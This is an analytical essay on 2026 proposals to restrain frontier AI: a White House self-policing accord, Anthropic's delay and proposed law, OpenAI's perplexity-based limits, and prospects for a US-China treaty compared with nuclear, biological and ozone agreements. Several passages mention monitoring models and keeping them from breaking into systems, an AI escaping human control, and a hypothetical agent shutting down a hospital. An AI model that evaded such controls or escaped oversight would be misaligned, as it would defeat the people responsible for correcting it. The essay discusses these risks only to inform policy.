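On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) describes it as voluntary. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to review what they did.

They met officials on 3 December to set dates, which CNA (2026) reports from a White House statement. By 31 December each company is to:

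- form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety;
- announce how it will introduce controls that monitor its models' alignment and keep them from entering computer systems in unexpected ways.

The companies are to have minimum standards for these controls in place by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have held a first meeting of an independent board committee by then.

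The accord covers more frontier developers than any earlier pledge, though no Chinese company signed. It also sets deadlines that outsiders can hold companies to. But it covers only how companies supervise their models, so a company could meet every deadline while training new models as fast as it liked. Each company also hires its own auditor, as companies do for their financial accounts, but the accord isn't backed by laws like those that specify what accounts must show and punish companies for false ones.

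### Amodei's proposed law

On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, in which he asked Congress to make restraint compulsory. He had already called for mandatory testing in June, as reported in Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The new essay has five principles, which UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) explains:

1. Companies would assess a model's risks before training it and before using it internally, as well as before release, and would report serious incidents publicly.
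2. Government agencies or licensed independent organisations would test models, and a regulator could block the release of one that was too dangerous.
3. Embedded evaluators would have access like an employee's.
4. A much stronger new model could not help build its successors for 60 to 90 days. An agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt.
5. Companies could not train or deploy models above certain levels of ability without adequate safeguards. An agency would set the levels.

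The 90-day waiting period is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better AI models. Suppose a company needs 120 days to build each new model and uses the previous one throughout. The wait lengthens the cycle to 210 days. If AI later cuts the building time to 30 days, the cycle takes 120 days with the wait and 30 without it. Even if building took no time, a company that relied on each model to build the next could produce only about four a year. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

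Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on itself. That would still allow 26 models a year, so it would barely slow a very fast cycle, but it does give staff two weeks to study each model first. The AI Futures Project's nine-month version would be far stricter.

A company could make the wait less effective by improving its models in small steps, none large enough to count as "much stronger", or by calling its work safety research. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic decides for itself which work counts as safety and which as capability. Some work might help with both, such as a program that finds faults in training code. A regulator could decide instead, but it would need to understand the company's research well enough to tell the difference.

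Zvi supports the proposals for risk reports and testing but worries that they would be too weak to constrain developers. He doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that Meta, xAI or Anthropic itself would find hard to game. The power to block a model would partly address this, since a regulator could refuse permission until it had a better report. Other critics want a much stricter law. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligence permanently, while Amodei calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

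### Anthropic's six-week delay

Amodei also announced that Anthropic had postponed pre-training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said no incident had caused the delay. Anthropic is using the time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and Amodei said the delay would last longer if the company wasn't satisfied with its progress by January. It has moved dozens of engineers from capability work to safety, security and compliance teams, and is moving more than 100 other employees. Smaller research projects continue, which UA.News says will make up for some of the lost time. Anthropic has also stopped general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

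Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If a company leads by three months, six weeks is half its lead. But as Tech Trenches objects, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule. Outsiders also won't see when training starts.

Anthropic's filing for its November public share sale gives some independent reason to believe in the delay. Anthropic already mentioned a delay of more than a month in the filing, dated 26 October, and a false statement in such a document can bring legal penalties. The filing's date also shows that Anthropic made the decision at least five weeks before it told the public. The announcement does not make the delay depend on what rivals do.

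### OpenAI's moving limits

A few hours after Amodei's essay, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published the company's own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*. It calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers could raise the limits as safety methods improved and people became more capable. To pass each threshold, a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards.

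Altman and Brockman want limits even on well-behaved systems. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports their argument that a perfectly aligned AI could still escape human control. To meet the first threshold, developers would have to show that people can still monitor what a model does, which has become harder as models have improved.

This proposal partly overlaps with Amodei's fifth principle. It suggests what to measure, but Constantin notes that OpenAI doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to a company that didn't.

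### Perplexity as a threshold

A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word. Perplexity measures how well it predicts text it hasn't seen. Suppose a test contains two tokens, and a model gives the correct ones probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8. Their product is 1/16, the same as if the model had given each token a probability of 1/4. Its perplexity is 4, as though it had been guessing among four equally likely tokens each time. A better model that gives both tokens a probability of 1/2 has a perplexity of 2.

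OpenAI publishes the logarithm of perplexity, which is about 1.39 for the first model and 0.69 for the second. The table shows OpenAI's results as given in The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. The perplexity is calculated from natural logarithms, which are usual for this measure.

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What OpenAI's models could do |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.7 | Hold a fluent conversation |
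| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.5 | Reason usefully in written steps |
| 0.76 (a later model) | 2.1 | Answer long-standing questions in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 (expected) | 2.0 | Unknown |

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made the case for the measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), eight days before Altman and Brockman's proposal. He thinks that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large body of data, and that better prediction leads to new abilities, including ones that nobody knows to test for. He proposes that developers stop at an agreed limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they reach a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. He hopes to have this in place before AI starts making major discoveries about how to train models, which he thinks could happen as soon as 2027.

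Unlike a compute limit, a perplexity limit wouldn't have to fall as algorithms improved, because perplexity measures the result of training. Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* quotes a METR employee who made a similar point in a personal capacity. Developers also measure prediction error throughout training, so they could stop a run when the error reached the limit.

But Pachocki concedes that perplexity is hard to compare across laboratories because they train and test their models on different data, according to Mint's *Explained*. OpenAI tested its models on company code they had not seen, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. A model trained mostly on code would do well on that test, while an equally capable one trained mostly on books might do badly.

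Companies also divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each give the word "thermometer" a total probability of 1/64. If one company treats the word as two tokens, its model's perplexity on it is 8, because 8 × 8 = 64. If the other treats it as three, its model's perplexity is 4. The second model appears twice as good even though the predictions are equally good. Developers could solve this by scoring each character instead of each token, and an independent body could keep a secret test text for all of them. Differences in training data would still affect the scores, though a varied enough text would reduce the effect.

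A limit on perplexity would also miss much of what makes models capable. Writing out a chain of reasoning greatly improves a model's abilities but, as Pachocki acknowledges, doesn't lower its perplexity. Zvi notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which OpenAI built almost three years apart, had similar perplexity scores. Over much of that period, the time horizon of OpenAI's models grew from minutes to hours. A perplexity cap at GPT-4's level might have allowed most of that progress. It would also have encouraged companies to put more effort into training that improves models without lowering perplexity.

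Some text is unpredictable, so the score has a lower limit, but nobody knows what it is either. Pachocki expects that near this limit, small improvements in perplexity will mean large gains in intelligence. A difference of 0.01 might then matter more than a difference of 0.08 did before, which makes measurement errors more serious.

These weaknesses make perplexity more useful as one of several warning signs than as the only threshold. Other developers would also have to publish comparable figures, which were not available as of late November. Microsoft's AI chief said laboratories' scores were not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) found no report that any rival had responded to the proposal.

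### Competition law, investors and rivals

American competition law restricts agreements between rivals that limit competition. Two airlines can share lessons about engine safety, but they can't agree to run fewer flights to raise fares. A promise by several AI companies to delay their next models might look more like the agreement about flights, even if they made it for safety reasons. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected public safety as a justification for engineers' agreement not to compete on price.

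Amodei says that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Altman has said that OpenAI doesn't need to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law before addressing AI safety. Both may be right, because a company can invite evaluators or publish its models' perplexity without any agreement with a rival, but a shared limit on the speed of progress is an agreement about how rivals compete. Companies could probably do much more than they have so far without needing an exemption.

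Investors are another obstacle. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion by selling shares in November, and warned in its filing that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. Shareholders who bought expecting rapid growth may object if the company slows down. They seem relaxed so far, as the shares rose about 7% on the morning the six-week delay became news, although Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy them that day. The rise is weak evidence of how investors would react to a year's delay, especially if a rival used that time to win Anthropic's customers.

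In September, a Google manager said the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. Google then released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. OpenAI and Anthropic also kept releasing models after calling for a slowdown. Amodei replies that slowing from an extremely fast pace to a fairly fast one gives up little advantage. This is persuasive if everyone slows down or the leader is far enough ahead. He estimates that American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, so if they all stopped while Chinese developers continued, they could expect to keep their lead for a year at most.

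### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of stirring up fear to achieve regulatory capture, in which a leading company shapes its industry's rules to hold back competitors. Critics have renewed the charge against Amodei's proposals. The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) argues that large firms can bear compliance costs and influence common standards more easily than new ones can. Audits costing $10 million a year, for example, would take 0.1% of a company's revenue at $10 billion but 10% at $100 million.

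A threshold would exempt small companies that don't train frontier models, and Amodei's waiting period would most delay whoever had the strongest new model, which is often Anthropic. But a newcomer that did reach the frontier would have less money to cover the same costs. Freedom Bunker also quotes the entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam, who says that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never discusses how to align the officials who would control it.

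The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts the charge. He argues that real capture happens slowly and mostly in private, whereas people are debating AI rules in public and are wary of the industry. That is a good point about Amodei's essays, but not all of Anthropic's lobbying is public. UA.News reports that in October somebody leaked a draft bill the company had been promoting in Congress, and that one of its top lobbyists then promised to revise it.

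The rules could be good whatever Anthropic's motives, since a law that a company favours because it hurts competitors could still prevent a disaster. Legislators could reduce the danger of regulatory capture by exempting smaller developers, paying for audits from public funds and letting someone other than the leading companies set the thresholds.

### Coordination or parallel restraint

So far the record mostly shows companies holding back independently of one another. Each pause in 2026 was one company's decision about its own models, and Anthropic didn't make its planned November delay depend on anyone else's. OpenAI says it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether rival laboratories follow comparable standards. If so, it can't be holding back on condition that its rivals do.

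The promises about embedded evaluators come closest to coordination, because OpenAI made its promise in response to Anthropic's. But Anthropic's promise didn't depend on anyone else following. The accord is a joint commitment to supervision and doesn't require anyone to slow down.

Developers could probably coordinate on a few things without governments. The leading companies could adopt a shared set of measurements, let each other's evaluators confirm a pause and promise to stop for a month or two if their closest rivals did. A pause that long might be enough to fix a known fault before training continued. They would struggle to agree on a lasting limit on the speed of development, because they would risk breaking competition law, couldn't punish a company that cheated and couldn't bind anyone who stayed out. According to *An Alien Mind Jakub Pachocki Warns Us*, Pachocki says OpenAI will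 hold off on further scaling alone if it has to. He also thinks the company can't manage the danger alone. Outlook Business' *OpenAI scientist warns AI could outpace human control calls for slowdowns* reports that he has called for governments and companies to work together.

The table compares the main steps and proposals. Only the proposed law would punish a breach, and Congress has not passed it.

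| Step | Stated threshold | Common measure | Outside checking | Consequence for breach | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, 2023 | More powerful than GPT-4 | None | Requested, never set up | None | Addressed to all; no frontier developer paused |
| Anthropic's pause pledge, dropped February 2026 | Safeguards behind abilities | The company's own tests | Limited | None | Anthropic |
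| Pauses of August and September 2026 | None agreed in advance | None | None required | None | OpenAI and Anthropic, separately |
| Embedded evaluators | None | None | Yes, with incomplete access | None | Anthropic and OpenAI |
| White House accord | None announced | None announced | Auditors the companies hire | None in law | Five American developers and Nvidia |
| Anthropic's delay and 14-day wait | The company's own judgement | None | Very little | None | Anthropic |
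| Amodei's proposed law | An agency would set it | An agency would choose it | Compulsory | Regulator could block a model | American developers |
| OpenAI's proposed limits | Not yet set | Perplexity and other tests | Not specified | Not specified | Meant for all; no rival reported to have joined |

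## How likely governments are to agree

Companies can delay a model for weeks or months, but only governments can bind every developer on their territory and negotiate with each other over developers elsewhere. Governments have agreed to limit dangerous technologies before, with very different results for nuclear weapons, biological weapons and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer.

### Nuclear weapons

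In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, an American financier, presented the United Nations with a plan to put atomic energy under international control. A new authority would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, starting with uranium mines, and inspect the rest. The Security Council would punish violators, and no country could veto the punishment. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, would give them up once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted states to ban and destroy the bombs first and settle the controls afterwards. The talks failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

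Either order left one side exposed. If controls came first, the Soviet Union would have to open its territory and stop its research while the United States still had bombs. If disarmament came first, the United States would give up its bombs in exchange for a promise. A halt to AI development raises a similar problem when one country is ahead, because the country behind may see the offer as a way to keep it behind.

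The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, required less. The five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 could keep theirs, and the other members promised not to build any. In return, those members would get access to civil nuclear technology, and the five would negotiate towards disarmament. Most countries had good reasons to accept. They didn't want their neighbours to have bombs, and some had an ally whose bombs protected them. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that members don't divert material from civil reactors to weapons.

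In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons during the 1970s. Nine have them today. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty probably helped limit the number, but it did not stop governments determined to build a bomb. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. Iraq joined and ran a secret weapons programme, whose extent inspectors discovered only after the 1991 Gulf War.

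The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty mainly restrained countries that didn't yet have nuclear weapons. A similar treaty for agent AGI would restrain every country except the United States and China, the two closest to building it.

### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids countries to develop, produce or stockpile germs and toxins as weapons. The United States had given up its own programme in 1969. Governments could accept a ban fairly easily because germs act slowly and unpredictably and can infect the army that uses them. The largest powers also had nuclear weapons and did not want poorer countries to acquire a cheap way of killing large numbers of people.

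The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union was one of the convention's three official custodians, and it expanded its biological weapons programme soon after signing. Tens of thousands of people took part, and much of the work went on inside Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to do civilian research. When anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, the government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence in 1992.

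Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent much of the 1990s negotiating a system of inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, partly to protect commercial and military secrets. Inspectors who wanted to read an AI developer's code would meet the same objection. The Soviet biological weapons programme also shows that a country can break a treaty it helped write, so the United States and China would each need to be able to check the other's compliance.

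### The ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were common in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that these gases could destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica had become much thinner. Two years later, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, in which rich countries agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Governments later agreed that rich countries would stop using them almost completely by 1996, and developing countries by 2010.

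Every country would suffer from more ultraviolet light if CFCs kept damaging the ozone layer, so each had a reason to want the others to stop making them. Chemical companies could make substitutes and expected to sell them. Members of the Montreal Protocol restricted trade in CFCs with countries that hadn't joined, and from 1990 a fund helped poorer countries pay for the change. Governments report how much their countries produce, and scientists can check the total by sampling the air. In 2018 scientists found that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising for several years. Other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

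The Montreal Protocol has ended nearly all production of the gases it covers, and every UN member has joined. But it doesn't refute Sotala and Yampolskiy's objection that no general, multi-use technology has ever been permanently abandoned, because people gave up one family of chemicals and kept using refrigerators.

### Why no base rate follows

The table compares the three technologies with agent AGI. The ratings are rough judgements.

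| Technology | Military value | Commercial value | How visible violations are | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Very high | Low, apart from civil power | Fairly high for large plants, very high for tests | An ally's protection, conventional weapons |
| Biological weapons | Low or doubtful | Almost none | Very low | Nuclear and conventional weapons |
| CFCs | Almost none | Moderate | High, because the gases stay in the air | Good ones within a few years |
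| Agent AGI | Possibly very high | Possibly enormous | High for large training runs, low for copies of a finished model | Existing models and narrower tools, for part of the work |

The success rate of past attempts at global coordination is a poor guide to the chance of an AI agreement, because it depends on what counts as a success. There are four cases if the Baruch Plan and the Non-Proliferation Treaty are treated as separate attempts. Only the Montreal Protocol came close to ending the practice it dealt with, which gives a success rate of 25%. The rate is 50% if the Non-Proliferation Treaty also counts as a success for probably slowing the spread of the bomb, and 75% if every treaty that governments signed counts. A different choice of cases would change all three figures, and four cases are too few to show which rate is closest to the truth.

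Agent AGI also combines features that made the earlier agreements hard. It could have the military value of a nuclear weapon and far more commercial value than CFCs, and a finished copy would be about as easy to hide as a small germ laboratory. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, a white paper from a 2018 workshop on great-power coordination, Duettmann, Afanasjeva and colleagues call nuclear weapons an imperfect precedent and want researchers to study the case further.

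An agent that escaped control could harm the country that built it, as CFCs could, whereas a country's nuclear bombs mainly endanger its enemies. A government that believed this would have a selfish reason to stop, which favours agreement. However, the evidence for the danger is weaker than it was for ozone in 1985, when scientists could measure the thinning layer.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

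Presidents Trump and Xi met three times in the seven months to November 2026, in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen. They plan to meet again in mid-December at the Miami summit of the G20, a group of the largest economies. After the Washington summit in September, the White House announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the technology's risks and benefits, due to meet next by November. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that nobody had made clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the summit produced no major breakthroughs.

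The channel looked even less definite two months later. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes it as a mechanism that the two governments have agreed in principle to explore, and its scope and operation remain unclear.

The Shenzhen meeting on 19 November lasted about an hour. Three days earlier, the United States had announced rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American AI chips in data centres outside China, which had been a possible way around US limits on chip sales. The next day, Beijing said it would take countermeasures if Washington went ahead. China's official account of the meeting didn't mention chips. According to Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper, Xi said the two countries should work together on AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control".

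The understanding about military decisions also came out of that meeting. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes the Treasury Secretary saying that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". As VOA points out, neither government put this in a written statement. The word "major" is also open to interpretation. If a general approves an air campaign and a machine then picks the targets, each side could say that a human had been involved. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden reached a narrower but firmer understanding that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House published it in its account of their meeting.

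Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", although he also called for care with a technology that had "some bad elements". Xi sounds more favourable to an agreement, but he has not proposed a limit on training. China's call for human control is weak evidence that it would accept a halt, because a government can call for human control and still build more capable systems, as American companies do. China also joined the rest of the G20 in September in backing American guidelines against creating new bodies to regulate AI.

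### Crisis communication and limits on development

A hotline and a limit on training solve different problems. If an AI agent shut down a Chinese hospital, a hotline would let American officials explain that nobody had ordered an attack. Both governments would benefit, and neither would have to give up any chips. A limit on training would require each government to give up military and commercial advantages and to trust that the other was doing the same.

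Governments have often agreed to communicate about a danger without agreeing to limit it. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, but did not agree to limit their long-range missiles until 1972, by which time the Soviet nuclear stockpile had roughly tripled. After the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in April 1986, governments took only five months to adopt a convention on warning each other of nuclear accidents, but it didn't require anyone to close a reactor.

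Bharath Reddy of the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, expects something similar with AI. His Indian Express article, *US and China are unlikely to limit the development of increasingly capable AI systems*, lists three things the two governments might do instead. The easiest is sharing news of incidents. They could also agree on common methods for testing models, including how to test a sandbox and which incidents to report. The hardest would be rules that let only identified customers use the models most capable of cyberattacks. Such rules conflict with open weights. Reddy adds that Chinese officials have discussed restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. If they did, the best open models might fall further behind the closed ones, which would make a later agreement easier to enforce.

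A modest channel might lay groundwork for limits. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other, and they would probably need technical staff to run the system. An agreement on training would need similar reporting rules and staff. Duettmann and colleagues recommend starting with concrete, low-stakes cooperation for this reason. But the channel could also replace limits if leaders pointed to it as proof that they had dealt with the problem.

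### The British proposal for a G20 compact

Britain takes over the G20 presidency from the United States at the end of the Miami summit. On 22 September its prime minister, Andy Burnham, told the United Nations that he would put AI at the centre of that presidency. His model was the G20's response to the 2008 financial crisis, when small working groups drew up principles that each country then carried out itself, according to ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026). Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government will seek an international agreement on AI regulation before introducing an AI law at home.

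On 30 November Burnham told a parliamentary committee that he wanted to conclude a "Manchester Compact" when G20 leaders meet in that city on 27 and 28 November 2027. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* describes its aims:

- People should be able to notice problems in AI systems and intervene.
- Developers should be open about risks and report incidents.
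- Independent experts should assess how well companies manage the risks.
- AI should benefit the public, for instance in science and medicine.

None of these would stop anyone from training a more capable model. Al Bayan, an Emirati newspaper, says the plan would set internationally agreed limits on acceptable risk rather than aim to halt development. Its strictness would depend on those limits. A compact that required developers to prove they could control a model before training a bigger one would slow them down a lot, while one that required only a published risk report might not slow them at all.

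A letter from the AI Security Institute supported Burnham. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes the institute's finding that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. The institute also said it was highly uncertain whether AI would outpace people's ability to control it. It plans to publish proposed technical standards before the Miami meeting, so governments may soon have something more specific to discuss.

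The United States is the main obstacle. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (Stan, 2026) reported on 1 September that Washington would press other members not to set up new oversight bodies. That week all the members backed the "Carolina Principles", non-binding guidelines under which governments should avoid creating AI regulators and make rules sector by sector. Leaders are due to adopt them formally in Miami, according to Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech*. Burnham would then be asking for independent oversight from governments that had just agreed to avoid creating new institutions to provide it. They could give the job to existing bodies such as his own AI Security Institute, but that institute needs access to American companies' models. Mitk, an Armenian news site, reported in September that the White House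 had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American testers had checked them.

enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek account of reporting by Politico, says few people know what form the compact will take. It expects Burnham to avoid any major step in Miami and to begin private talks. A senior figure familiar with the discussions described the approach as close to a "coalition of the willing". Such a coalition could agree on testing standards without the two powers, but it couldn't stop agent AGI, because it would leave out the countries where most frontier development happens.

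Earlier international statements have had the same weakness. In 2023 Britain persuaded 28 countries, including the United States and China, to sign the Bletchley Declaration. The UK government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* calls it a shared understanding of the risks and opportunities, but the declaration set no limits. *India's message clear, trade should be trusted* (Mohan, 2025) reports that India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, proposed a global AI compact at the G20 in November 2025, with human oversight and a ban on using AI for crime and terrorism. The United States was boycotting that summit. During the UN meetings in September 2026, 22 countries adopted a declaration on frontier AI that proposed a system of global oversight. According to Mitk, neither the United States nor Britain signed, and British officials worried that formal agreements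 might alienate the White House.

Private support has grown faster than official support. On 4 December, executives from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies attended a reception where King Charles launched a set of AI principles. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) says the principles call on developers and users to share responsibility for foreseeable harm but are not meant to shape future regulation.

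### Published probabilities

Metaculus, a website that combines volunteers' forecasts, has asked two questions about an AI treaty. *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) covers any treaty that "controls or monitors AI development". *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development* is about whether the US and China will sign such a treaty before a given year. The table gives forecasts from different dates, including one from October 2024 and one from August 2025 in Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures*.

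| Event | Date of forecast | 2030 | 2035 | 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both are party to a treaty | October 2024 | 20% | 30% | 37% |
| Both are party to a treaty | July 2025 | 19% | 30% | 40% |
| Both are party to a treaty | August 2025 | 16% | 25% | Not given |
| Both have signed a treaty | January 2025 | 35% | 59% | 71% |

The answers to the two questions suggest that a signed treaty would have only about an even chance of binding both countries by the same date, since 20% is a little over half of 35%, and 37% is about half of 71%. That is plausible, because the United States and China both signed a treaty in 1996 that bans all nuclear tests, and neither has ratified it. But the gap may also come from differences between small groups of forecasters. Only 19 people had answered the question about signing, and 22 had answered the other by August 2025.

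Both questions also cover agreements weaker than a halt. A treaty that only required countries to report large training runs to each other would probably count, because it would monitor AI development. The chance of a binding limit should therefore be lower than these figures. But the forecasts predate the break-ins of 2026 and the talks that followed, and either could have changed people's minds.

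Forecasters have also considered limits that one country might impose. In June 2026 Metaculus gave a 39.9% chance that the United States would restrict compute capacity before 2050, based on 106 forecasters. An earlier Metaculus question, *Will the US place restrictions on the total compute capacity*, asked whether the country would limit before 2026 how much compute individuals or companies could have, and the answer was no. On Manifold, where people bet with play money, the chance that any developed country would set a limit on compute for AI training by 2026 was 21% in April 2025 and 17% that December. In April 2025 Manifold also gave a 37% chance that by 2028 the United States would have a policy for rapidly shutting down large computing clusters and training runs.

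National limits could come from concerns other than AI safety. Manifold's rules for its question on compute capacity mention cryptocurrency and the environment as possible reasons. A country that capped data centres to protect its electricity supply would make the forecast come true without an agreement with a rival.

None of these forecasts is the probability of a binding halt on agent AGI, and people who propose a halt often describe what it would require without saying how likely it is. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts plans for avoiding an AI disaster by the political will they need. With strong international cooperation, developers might have ten years to work on safety. They might have one to three years with only the American government's support, and two to nine months with only a leading company's support. So even if governments failed to agree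 on a treaty, they could still give developers some time to work on safety.

### Combining the chances

An agreement would prevent agent AGI only if both governments wanted limits, they agreed on terms, and the agreement took effect before anybody built the system. Suppose someone estimates the chance of each step separately, at 35% for each of the first two and 50% for the third. Multiplying these gives about 6%. All the numbers in this example are invented to show how the calculation works.

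The first two steps are not independent, because a serious accident could affect both. After seeing an AI system cause a disaster, a government would be more likely to want limits and to accept foreign inspectors to get them. Suppose such an accident has a 25% chance of happening in the next few years.

| Step | If there is an accident | If there isn't | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both governments want limits | 80% | 20% | 35% |
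| They would agree on terms if both wanted limits | 80% | 20% | 35% |
| Both steps succeed | 64% | 4% | 19% |

The first two steps still average 35% each, but the chance that both succeed is 0.25 × 64% + 0.75 × 4% = 19%, higher than the roughly 12% that comes from multiplying the averages. Most of the 19% comes from the cases with an accident. If both governments want limits, an accident is fairly likely to be the reason, so the chance that they then agree on terms is 19/35, or about 54%, rather than 35%.

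If the third step still has a 50% chance, the total rises from about 6% to 9.5%. But an accident serious enough to change governments' minds would probably involve a very capable system, so it might come late. Suppose an agreement reached after an accident has only a 30% chance of taking effect in time, while one reached without an accident still has a 50% chance. The total is then 0.16 × 0.3 + 0.03 × 0.5, or about 6%, so in this example the late start cancels the increase from the accident.

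Treaties with many members can also take years to come into force. The Montreal Protocol took about 15 months from signing, the Non-Proliferation Treaty 20 months and the Biological Weapons Convention almost three years. With similar delays, a compact signed in Manchester would take effect between early 2029 and late 2030. Two governments can move faster. The missile limits that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in May 1972 took effect that October. If a halt needs to come soon, a deal between the United States and China is therefore a better prospect than a treaty open to all countries, and others could join later.

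### Whether an accident would bring agreement

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that military AI mistakes will keep killing people "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider". Before that happens, he wants governments to work out how such mistakes could start or worsen a war.

Some past cases support his view. The Montreal Protocol came soon after the discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole, and the hotline between Washington and Moscow and the ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere came after the Cuban missile crisis. But governments often dealt only with the problem they had just seen. Countries went on testing bombs underground after 1963 and building reactors after Chernobyl. The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk led to no agreement, because the Soviet government hid the cause.

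The AI incidents of 2026 have had a similarly limited effect. The break-in at Hugging Face in July and the breach in Australia helped make the case for an incident channel. The two governments announced the channel in the same month that Trump, at the United Nations, rejected international control of AI. This response suggests that a worse accident might lead to stricter rules on testing and access rather than a halt.

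Forecasters don't seem to expect governments to respond well even to an enormous disaster. On a Metaculus question from August 2025, 34 forecasters put the chance at 78% that governments' response would be "insufficient" if AI killed over a million people before 2050. People can disagree about what is sufficient, so the figure is more a measure of low confidence in governments than a forecast about any particular policy.

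An accident could also make agreement less likely. If Chinese agents damaged American banks, some officials would take it as a reason to stop, but others might suspect a deliberate attack. In November Bessent said that keeping American laboratories ahead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks. Someone who believes that will want to build faster after a worse attack. An accident is most likely to help if its cause is public and both governments can see that the developer lost control. An incident channel might keep the two sides from blaming each other before they know what happened.

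The kind of harm also affects which restrictions governments are likely to agree on. Burnham said in November that Britain was treating a cyberattack on its welfare ministry as AI-enabled, though investigators had not established who was responsible. If people used AI to carry out the attack, the obvious remedy is to restrict who can use capable models. That wouldn't stop developers from training better models and using them internally.

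### Pessimists and optimists

Reddy argues for pessimism because both companies and countries are racing. A company that slows down may lose customers and investors to its competitors, and a country that makes all its companies slow down may lose power to its rivals. A national law can solve the first problem, but it makes the second more obvious. The Trump administration has resisted calls to slow down and is using chip controls to keep the US lead over China.

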